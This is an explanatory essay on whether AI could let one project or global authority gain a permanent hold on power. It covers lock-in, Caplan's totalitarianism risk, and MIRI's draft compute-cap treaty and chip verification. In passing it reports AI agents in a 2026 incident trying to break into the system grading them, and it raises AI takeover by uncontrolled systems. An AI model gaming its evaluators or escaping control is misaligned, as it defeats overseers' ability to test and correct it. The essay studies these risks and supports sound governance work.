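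This conflicts with MAIM over how vulnerable AI projects should be. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to stay open to sabotage, because rivals could not otherwise deter them, while Frelinger and Mueller want them to be harder to disrupt. Which is safer depends mainly on whether the first state to build AGI would gain a brief or a permanent advantage. Rivals could wait out a brief advantage and recover, but they might have no chance to recover from a permanent one.

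### How the first AGI project could come to rule

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in a Forethought note on AGI and world government that the advantage could well be permanent. Anyone who builds an AGI has to decide what principles it will follow and whose instructions it will obey. They think the obvious arrangement is to let the project's governing board make the final decision whenever the principles are unclear or someone wants to change them. If alignment works, the board's control would extend to the later systems that the AGI helps to build.

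A board could accept limits on its own power. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and restricting what even senior executives can do with them. These limits would help only if the board could not order the systems retrained, so someone outside the project would need to be able to check for retraining.

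MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate a decisive strategic advantage with a hypothetical project that uses superintelligence to automate over 99% of the economy, rapidly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project might also claim the resources of space first. They describe this scenario as speculative, but a project would not need to do all of it. Disabling rival projects and nuclear forces would probably be enough.

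The leading project would still succeed only if others failed to stop it. A private company is easier to stop than a government-led project, which has no higher authority at home and would face pressure mainly from abroad. The most advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and new chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They would have much less bargaining power if better software alone produced most of the progress, or once the leader could make its own chips. They would also have to act before the leader was strong enough to ignore them.

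A coalition would be harder to restrain than a single government, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer powerful opponents. A joint AGI project might therefore share power better among its members but leave outsiders more helpless. MacAskill and Hadshar note that frightened outsiders might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack before it was too late.

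MacAskill is somewhat hopeful because the leaders of both the United States and China would probably dislike a very rapid explosion. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in charge of it. He also thinks neither could hide an acceleration from the other for long, so each would have repeated chances to respond if the other cheated. The critics of MAIM are much less confident about what spies would notice, and if they are right, an agreement would need inspections.

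### How large a lead would be enough?

The argument depends on how far ahead the leader is when AI takes over AI research, and on how much faster the research then goes. The table assumes that the leader automates its research some months before its closest rival, and that its progress immediately speeds up. It shows the leader's advantage when the rival automates its own research, measured in time at the old rate of progress. The middle column matches a remark by Sam Altman, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, about doing a decade of research in a year. The last column matches his more extreme case of a decade in a month.

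| Lead when research is automated | Progress twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 120 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 10 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2½ years | 30 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 120 years |

Nobody knows how many years of progress would be decisive. A four-year atomic monopoly did not let the United States run the world, although it had few bombs for most of that time and no AI to build more. Six months' worth of progress is therefore unlikely to be enough. Ten years' worth might well be, and thirty probably would if the leader could turn it into weapons. If progress doubled in speed, the leader would need to be several years ahead. At ten times the speed, a lead of about a year might be enough, and at 120 times, even a month could be.

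These figures assume that the acceleration lasts until the rival reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began. It could end earlier if researchers ran out of chips or if experiments took too long. A rival might also erase the lead overnight by stealing the model weights. However large its advantage, a leader that started three months early has only three months to disable the rival before the rival's own research accelerates, so a short lead is decisive only if superintelligence can affect the physical world very quickly.

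The evidence from 2026 does not suggest anyone has a decisive lead yet. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney thought in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart, and Amodei still treated China as a close rival in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have little reason to exchange data on their progress if either expected to dominate the other. With leads of months, progress would have to speed up at least tenfold before the argument became a serious worry.

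Evidence on how fast AI research could accelerate is less reassuring. Even OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure this, so outsiders might not recognise a dangerous acceleration when it began. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. A modest effect from assistance may reveal little about full autonomy, because people limit the pace of research for as long as they are needed. A small gap between developers is therefore a good reason to doubt that one of them will soon rule the world, but it would offer much less protection once research was fully automated.

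### Wendt's inevitable world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt predicts a world state without relying on AI or on anyone having a large lead. He describes five stages: a system of states, a society of states with some common rules, a world society that includes individuals, collective security, and finally a world state. He argues that each stage before the last is unstable because it leaves some people or states without secure recognition as equals. Wendt expects most of the world to come to accept a common authority over about two centuries, whereas MacAskill and Hadshar describe a sudden concentration of power.

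The main objection is that people could choose otherwise. In a 2005 reply, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon pointed out that Wendt was famous for arguing that states make their own international system by how they treat each other. If so, they could make one that stops short of a world state and keep it. Wendt answers that choices affect the speed and the route, but that any stopping place will eventually prove unstable. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for his theory. They made war between great powers far more destructive, as the theory requires, yet the states that had them mostly responded with deterrence, hotlines and arms-control treaties, and kept their sovereignty. Wendt could reply that 80 years is too short a test, but he could say the same after 200 years, so this defence makes his theory hard to test.

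## What lock-in is, and whether a global authority makes it likelier

Wendt expects a world state to last because it would secure equal recognition for everyone. Critics of world government fear that it would last even if it governed badly. A bad national government can lose a war, or fall so far behind its neighbours that its own officials stop believing in it. A world government would have no neighbours, and AI might also make it less dependent on leaders who age and soldiers who can disobey. But a world of separate states could also get locked into a bad outcome, so a fair comparison has to consider the risk under both arrangements.

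### Three definitions

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) introduced lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, quotes this definition but doesn't adopt it, because it depends on whose power to change things is being considered. The paper instead defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. The odds are those an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations, so a lock-in could happen without anyone alive noticing.

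Instead of lock-in, William MacAskill prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he applies the term to effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect even the distant future to be. He regards lock-in as a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

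The definitions give different answers in some important cases.

| Case | Ord | Finnveden and colleagues | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator who could change course but never will | Unclear, because change is easy for the dictator and almost impossible for everyone else | Yes, once a change of mind is very unlikely | Yes, if someone else could easily have taken power |
| A democracy that lasts | Only if voters would find it almost impossible to abolish | Yes for the system, no for the laws it will pass | Yes, if it could easily have failed and its survival affects how good the future is |
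| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its effect on value depends on who comes next |

MacAskill considers a world dictator a central case of lock-in. He is dissatisfied with definitions based on whether escape is possible, because a dictator might still give up power or come to hold better values. But dictators need never hear an opposing argument, and MacAskill thinks people who seize power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. When such a person takes power, it therefore changes what to expect from the future, even if it does not settle every detail.

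Lock-in can be good, as the example of the lasting democracy shows. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But it matters which part is permanent. A guarantee that people can always vote out their rulers would leave much more of the future open than a guarantee that today's democracies will always dominate other countries. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises Amodei for imagining an "eternal 1991", in which AI gives liberal democracy a permanent advantage, after he spent pages describing how fragile democracy is.

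Extinction would lock in the end of humanity's part in the future, but it might not leave this part of the universe empty. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle here. With a 50% chance for each, the chance that this part of the universe stayed empty would be only 25%. Judging the long-run loss from extinction therefore requires a view about whether the replacements would be better or worse than humanity.

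The definition from *AGI and Lock-in* is the most useful for comparing institutions, because it applies equally to a tyrant, a constitution and a process that nobody controls. One weakness, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't distinguish a society that rashly decides to freeze itself in its current form from one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

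### How AI could make an institution last

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in feasible. They imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. They think this institution could use AI of roughly human ability to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't say how likely anyone is to do this.

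The institution would first have to preserve its founders' values. Writing does this badly. The Bible, for example, does not contain enough detail for us to work out what its writers would think of a new technology. An AGI could instead question the founders at length about difficult cases, and its builders could then store the whole AGI. If brain emulation became possible, they could store the founders' minds.

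Stored data can become corrupted, but this is a problem that engineers know how to solve. A computer can do each step several times on separate hardware and use the most common answer. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of error, independently of the others. The chance that most of the copies are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 3 million with seven. Each extra pair cuts the risk about thirtyfold, so a computation with 30 times as many steps needs only two more copies of each step to be equally safe. In general, a computation with *w* operations takes about

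*w* log *w*

operations once it is protected. If *w* rises from a million to a trillion, log *w* only doubles, so even an enormous computation remains affordable. The method fails if one event damages every copy at once, as a meteor might. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the world and replace any that it lost.

The institution must then act on the values. Human institutions have to delegate to people who also care about their own survival and status. An institution with AGI could instead automate every job it depended on, from commanding soldiers to generating electricity. The AI systems doing these jobs would have to be aligned with the institution's values, but this might be easier than the alignment problem that AI companies face. The systems would not need to be superhuman or to keep up with less careful rivals, which a dominant institution could ban. The institution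 could also use slow and expensive methods, such as studying every part of each system in detail.

Even a perfectly stored system could change its goals as it learned, because error correction does not protect against changes that come from processing information correctly. The institution could deal with this by regularly resetting its AI staff to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the situation and let them argue. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US constitution. The institution could also run AI staff through simulated crises and examine their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

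Some new idea might still turn every copy against the original goal. An institution that feared this enough could ban the idea or halt philosophy altogether. Moral reflection might lead everyone to similar conclusions, wherever they started. If so, an institution could preserve an arbitrary set of values only if it refused to reflect.

Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, a separate loyal AI could watch each person. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for eight AI chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, about six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and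 a hundredfold fall would reduce the total to $7 trillion a year.

A dominant institution could probably stay in power with much less control. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission. It might not need to censor anyone, because even people who shared none of its values would be unable to threaten it.

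### Why regimes have fallen in the past

No regime has come close to lasting a million years, which seems to be evidence against lock-in on that scale. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the main causes of past change could disappear.

Foreign powers ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. They can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost eliminated guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A government of the whole world would have no foreign powers. Pressure from foreign powers is the only cause of change that the existence of a global authority would remove by itself.

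Death also brings change, because successors often disagree with the people they replace. AI systems need not die, and medicine might let human rulers live indefinitely. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways. Immortality would matter much more for a ruler who had already dealt with the other threats to their power.

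New technology can favour new values. Farming helped hierarchical societies grow, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would stop if civilisation discovered every important technology. They could stop much earlier under a regime with overwhelming power and unlimited loyal AI, which could adopt a useful invention before a weaker group used it to catch up.

Coups and revolutions usually succeed when soldiers or police join them or stand aside. AI forces loyal to the regime would do neither, so a revolt could succeed only by defeating them. That would be almost impossible if the regime was far stronger than its population.

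### How confident to be

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing values and suppressing challengers are solid. They are less sure about aligning the AI and preventing drift, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are especially confident that a regime could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years if aliens don't interfere, and say the arguments support at least a 20% chance.

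Reliable alignment is the weakest step. A regime that tested its AI for loyalty could not trust the results if the AI behaved like the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which tried to break into the system grading them. The incident shows that a leading developer could not reliably control its agents in 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about what a world power could do with decades to work on the problem and no competitors.

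Poor alignment offers protection against a permanent human dictatorship, but it creates a different danger. If developers kept building more capable systems that they could not control, AI would probably take over. That takeover could itself lock in values that no human had chosen.

A regime also would not need perfect methods at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Suppose the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each period. If every period lasted 10 years, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be less than 1 in 30,000. If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 of them add up to more than a million years, and the regime has a 17% chance of surviving them all. With a 99% chance per period, this rises to 84%. The doubling is an assumption, and if the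 regime stopped getting better at protecting itself, the periods would stop lengthening, as in the first case. But the example shows why a government that looks only moderately secure could already be on its way to lock-in.

### From Kant's despotism to Caplan's

Kant predicted that a government that grew too large would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy, because "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent" (*First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*). He preferred even the constant risk of war between independent states, and hoped that a balance between them would bring peace.

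Scholars disagree about Kant's objection to a world state. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only its violent creation, and Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that most states began in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. On Fang's reading, Kant hoped that public debate would gradually reform individual states. A world state would weaken this hope because its affairs would be too remote for most people to care about, and because its rulers would no longer need to allow the freedom that makes a country rich enough to compete with its neighbours.

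Kant's despotism is almost the opposite of a lock-in, because he expected it to collapse. He thought a government loses control as it grows. AI could remove that limit by administering and policing every district equally well. The two problems that Fang identifies would remain, so AI could make an unstable despotism last.

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a more detailed argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure while starving millions of people. The regimes softened because later leaders did not want to rule the same way. Khrushchev freed most of the slave labourers, Deng moved China towards markets, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. In Caplan's view, better surveillance of the public would hardly have helped the regimes, because the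 main threat to them came from secret sceptics within the party.

Many of these sceptics had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state could cut itself off, as Albania did, but it would then stop learning from others and fall behind until a rival could remove it. Caplan argues that a world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no free society for sceptics to envy and no rival to remove the government if it stagnated.

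Caplan put numbers on the danger that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more:

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents remain free to use it as they wish | 3% |
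| The same screening, but with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan's case rests mainly on the 250-fold difference in risk between one country and many. If 0.1% is the lowest figure for any world with more than one country, his estimates imply at most about a 20% chance that the world unites. These are one economist's guesses, as he says himself. He added on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. He also accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action. But he argues that people have often exaggerated such dangers, and that fear of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government that turned out to be worse.

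AI casts doubt on both of Caplan's estimates. Loyal AI staff would solve the problem of secret sceptics more thoroughly than the brain scans and genetic screening he imagined, which suggests that 25% may be too low. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that, without competing states, a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time. But AI also makes 0.1% hard to defend. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, because he thought nobody could monopolise a breakthrough for long enough to conquer the world. If the first AGI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, having many countries at the start would offer little protection. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan's reply also relied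 on the assumption that nobody could monopolise a breakthrough, which AI now makes doubtful.

### Stagnation

A world government could also do lasting harm without being cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that software, legal codes and empires tend to decay as they age. Programmers add features to a large system until its parts depend on each other so heavily that each change is hard to make, and eventually they replace the whole system. Older companies grow more slowly than younger ones, but an industry with many firms still keeps innovating because new firms can overtake those that decline.

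Hanson leaves open whether global governance would behave like an industry or like a single firm, and wonders whether a simple system with few connections between its parts might avoid decay. He doesn't think the danger requires a formal world government. Officials in different countries already copy each other's policies on medicine, finance and nuclear power, so a bad rule can spread almost everywhere without anyone imposing it.

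Decay might make a bad government easier to replace, but it is riskier in a world government. When a national government collapses, its neighbours can help the country recover, whereas the collapse of a world government could ruin everyone. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes a different danger, a world government that works well but has the wrong goals. His example is futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goal was to survive for as long as possible while keeping residents content, it might prevent rivals from arising while humanity dwindled towards extinction. With a better goal, Hanson thinks, the same system might prevent civilisation from collapsing. An authority's competence is therefore reassuring only if people can correct its goals.

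Trying to prevent every kind of lock-in could require an oppressive authority. Some longtermists propose a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then deliberates, perhaps for centuries, before taking any irreversible step. In an article excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson replies that countless small choices regularly add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Stopping these for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a few other disasters. This favours giving an authority a short list of things to prevent, rather than asking it to prevent all lock-in.

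### Lock-in without an authority

Competition can also lock in an outcome, even if nobody wants it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity, and most people probably would not have.

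Assadi calls a future that develops in this way "evolutionary". Digital minds, for example, might compete for work by copying and modifying themselves. Those that cared only about work could displace the rest. In an extreme case that Bostrom describes, they might even stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete. Settlers in space might similarly lose out to rivals that used every resource to reproduce and claim more territory.

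People today often follow practices that seem to make them less competitive. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Such practices can survive because most people live well above subsistence, and because technology changes before competition has eliminated the less competitive practices. If growth and invention eventually stopped, competition would have unlimited time to eliminate them, and whatever gave an advantage might then remain dominant forever.

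Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so large that communities could ignore competitors. If each has a 30% chance of arising when those listed before it do not, the chance that none arises is 0.7³, or about 34%. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least that high. Assadi does not claim that such a future would necessarily be bad, and he warns that attempts to prevent it could create serious dangers.

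A strong defensive advantage could stop competition but cause a different kind of lock-in. MacAskill points out that any country could use loyal AI to entrench its own regime. If no country could successfully invade another, every regime existing then might survive permanently, whether democratic or dictatorial. Caplan describes a worse version, taken from Orwell's *1984*, in which a few totalitarian states share the world. None has a free neighbour to make it look bad, and each can use the others as enemies to keep its supporters loyal. A world of several states would therefore be safer than one government only if at least one state stayed free and could defend itself.

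Claims on space could lock in power even sooner. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. The craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industry on arrival. If settled star systems were easy to defend, whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would give nearly everything to the leading power of the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

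A global authority could delay launches to settle space until people had agreed on a fair way to share it, but it could also make an unfair division permanent. Without an authority, a single country or company might decide the division by launching first. Finnveden and colleagues count even a division among many groups as a possible lock-in. If the groups spread out in different directions, they could permanently lose the ability to coordinate.

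### A break-even comparison

Since lock-in is possible with or without a global authority, the case for one depends partly on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how much it would increase the risk of lock-in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% without an authority and 5% with one. If civilisation avoids catastrophe, the chance of a bad lock-in is 10% without an authority and an unknown *x* with one.

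The world avoids both dangers with a probability of 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%, without the authority, and 0.95 × (1 − *x*) with it. The two are equal when

*x* = 1 − 0.72/0.95 ≈ 24%.

The authority is worse only if it raises the chance of a bad lock-in from 10% to more than about 24%. Changing one assumption at a time moves that threshold a lot.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of lock-in |
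|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The authority reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 15% | 15% |
| The chance of bad lock-in without an authority is 30% | 41% |
| Creating the authority carries a 10% chance of a catastrophic war | 16% |
| Bad lock-in is half as bad as catastrophe | 40% |
| Bad lock-in is twice as bad as catastrophe | 16% |
| The risk of catastrophe recurs in each of five centuries, but lock-in is a single risk | 62% |

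Caplan's estimates would count against the authority. If the chance of lock-in is 0.1% among many countries and 25% under one government, the world has an 80% chance of avoiding both dangers without the authority and a 71% chance with it. But he was estimating only the risk of totalitarianism, and competition, stalemate and a scramble for space could also lock in a bad future. If these raise the chance of lock-in without an authority to 10%, the world's chance of avoiding both dangers falls to 72%, almost the same as with the authority. Much of the disagreement about world government is therefore about how safe the world would be without one.

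Which of the two outcomes is worse is partly a moral question. A disaster that killed 15% of the population, which meets Bostrom's definition of devastation, might be much less bad than a permanent tyranny because most people would recover from it. Human extinction is harder to compare with tyranny. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, though someone living under a dull but tolerable world government would probably prefer that to extinction.

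The model also treats every future that avoids both dangers as equally good, though an authority might make such futures better by sharing wealth more fairly, or worse by suppressing useful experiments. It treats the two dangers as separate, although an AI takeover could be both a catastrophe and a lock-in. The row about war reflects an old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Rousseau, that people might do more harm in creating a world government than it could prevent.

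Perhaps the most important omission is that an authority can be stronger or weaker. The powers that would help it prevent catastrophe, such as surveillance and control of weapons, would also help it entrench itself. Suppose that a strong authority reduces the chance of catastrophe to 5% but raises the chance of lock-in to 20%, while a weaker one reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 10% but raises the chance of lock-in only to 12%. The chance of avoiding both is then 76% under the strong authority and 79% under the weaker one, compared with 72% with no authority. With these numbers, the world is better off with an authority, but should not choose the one that is best at preventing catastrophe.

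## Treaties and international agencies for AI

Whether a stronger global authority is worth the extra risk of lock-in depends on what its extra powers would achieve. Proposals for governing AI mostly rely on four powers: assessing the evidence, setting standards and certifying those who meet them, inspecting, and limiting what anyone may train.

Two papers from 2023 set out much of this range. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed the jobs an international body might do for AI and looked for existing organisations that do similar ones. Robert Trager, one of its authors, also co-wrote *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which argued for certifying whole countries instead of individual companies.

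### Assessment and certification

A scientific commission would have the least power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* uses the UN's climate panel as a model. One of the panel's assessments was written by 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. A commission on AI would have much less research to draw on, and governments might expect the experts they nominated to defend national interests. According to the paper, a commission with broad political membership is unlikely to reach a scientific consensus.

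Even a clear consensus would not stop a developer, but it could help in a trust dilemma by giving rivals a shared view of the danger. The lock-in risk is very small because anyone who disagrees can publish a rival assessment.

Certification puts more pressure on states. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and monitors whether governments apply them, and states can close their airspace to flights from countries that fall short. An AI organisation could similarly certify national regulators. Its members would enforce the standards, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, by refusing to import AI from uncertified countries, and might also deny them chips. If a country let its companies skip safety tests, those companies would lose foreign customers and have a reason to ask their own government for stricter rules.

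This may be strong enough to deal with unsafe products, but it would do little about a government or company that built a dangerous system for its own use and had nothing to export. Standards also take a long time to agree, while a frontier model can become outdated and widely available within a year. The lock-in risk is moderate. A club of rich countries could write rules that suited its own companies and make everyone else accept them as a condition of market access, but a government that disliked the rules could leave without giving up its technology.

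### A treaty to limit training

Limits on training would cover AI systems that are never sold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a treaty with such limits, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It included a "Moratorium Threshold", a limit on computing power that no AI system could exceed, and a "Danger Threshold" that would trigger regulation.

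The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They want to halt the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition that applies its rules worldwide.

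The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would submit their code and data in advance, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal without a special exemption.
- Models that already existed could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

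These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds.

The draft would also ban some research, including work to make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train and to design more efficient AI chips. It would still allow research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis.

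Penalties would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The response would have to be proportionate and could not be a pretext for conquest, and other members would agree not to retaliate. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rivals, but with agreed rules about when it is justified.

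### How inspectors would check the limit

Each country would begin by declaring every cluster of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Within 120 days, countries would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and register the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

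Counting chips is not enough, because the same chips can run an existing model, which the draft allows, or train a new one. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun part of a declared job to check the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that devices vetted by both sides could record random samples of the data passing between parts of a cluster, which inspectors could then check for signs of undeclared work.

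Another method is to connect chips with slow cables. This could prevent large-scale training but still let the chips run models, because training requires them to exchange much more data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this promising but warns that it has many drawbacks and depends on current training methods.

The hardest task is finding undeclared chips. This table, based on figures from Scher and colleagues, shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit and when authorities would aim to have them registered.

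| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Intelligence services could probably also find clusters of around 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find clusters of 1,000, and finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. For clusters that small, authorities would have to rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

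Smuggling makes a limit on training compute harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors are therefore much better at preventing a huge secret project than at catching every violation, which may be good enough while dangerous systems still need huge projects.

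Under the draft, a member could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would both have to approve it. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, even though a refusal would look suspicious and each would still have its own spies.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

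Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP now, then after *t* years it will take

10²⁴ / 3*ᵗ*.

That is about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two, and it falls below 10²², the level at which monitoring begins, after a little over four years. Sixteen undeclared chips could then do in a week what would take them two years today.

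The coalition could respond by lowering its limits at the same rate. It would then have to monitor clusters of more than five H100s after one year, and individual H100s after two and a half. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the coalition would have to monitor ordinary home computers one or two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce such agreements, excludes consumer chips.

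Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size could make an existing limit unsafe before anyone could change it. The draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree.

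The limits have been weakening even without a treaty. The threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP was chosen partly because it was slightly below the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. If algorithms have continued to improve at the same rate since August 2025, 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP then, so a model trained within the limit could already be better than DeepSeek-V3.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines this part of the plan and notes that who does the verifying affects both the security risks and whether governments would agree. A large programme would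 be hard to hide, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

Another weakness of the research ban has become more serious since 2025. The draft assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research. By July 2026, employees of leading AI companies were warning about automated AI research. If existing models can do a significant share of this research, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and a government could use the same access to watch its critics.

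### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspections show that much of this is practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It also offers a similar bargain, letting countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they accept inspection.

AI chips are in one way easier to control than uranium because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent international control of chips made there. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States.

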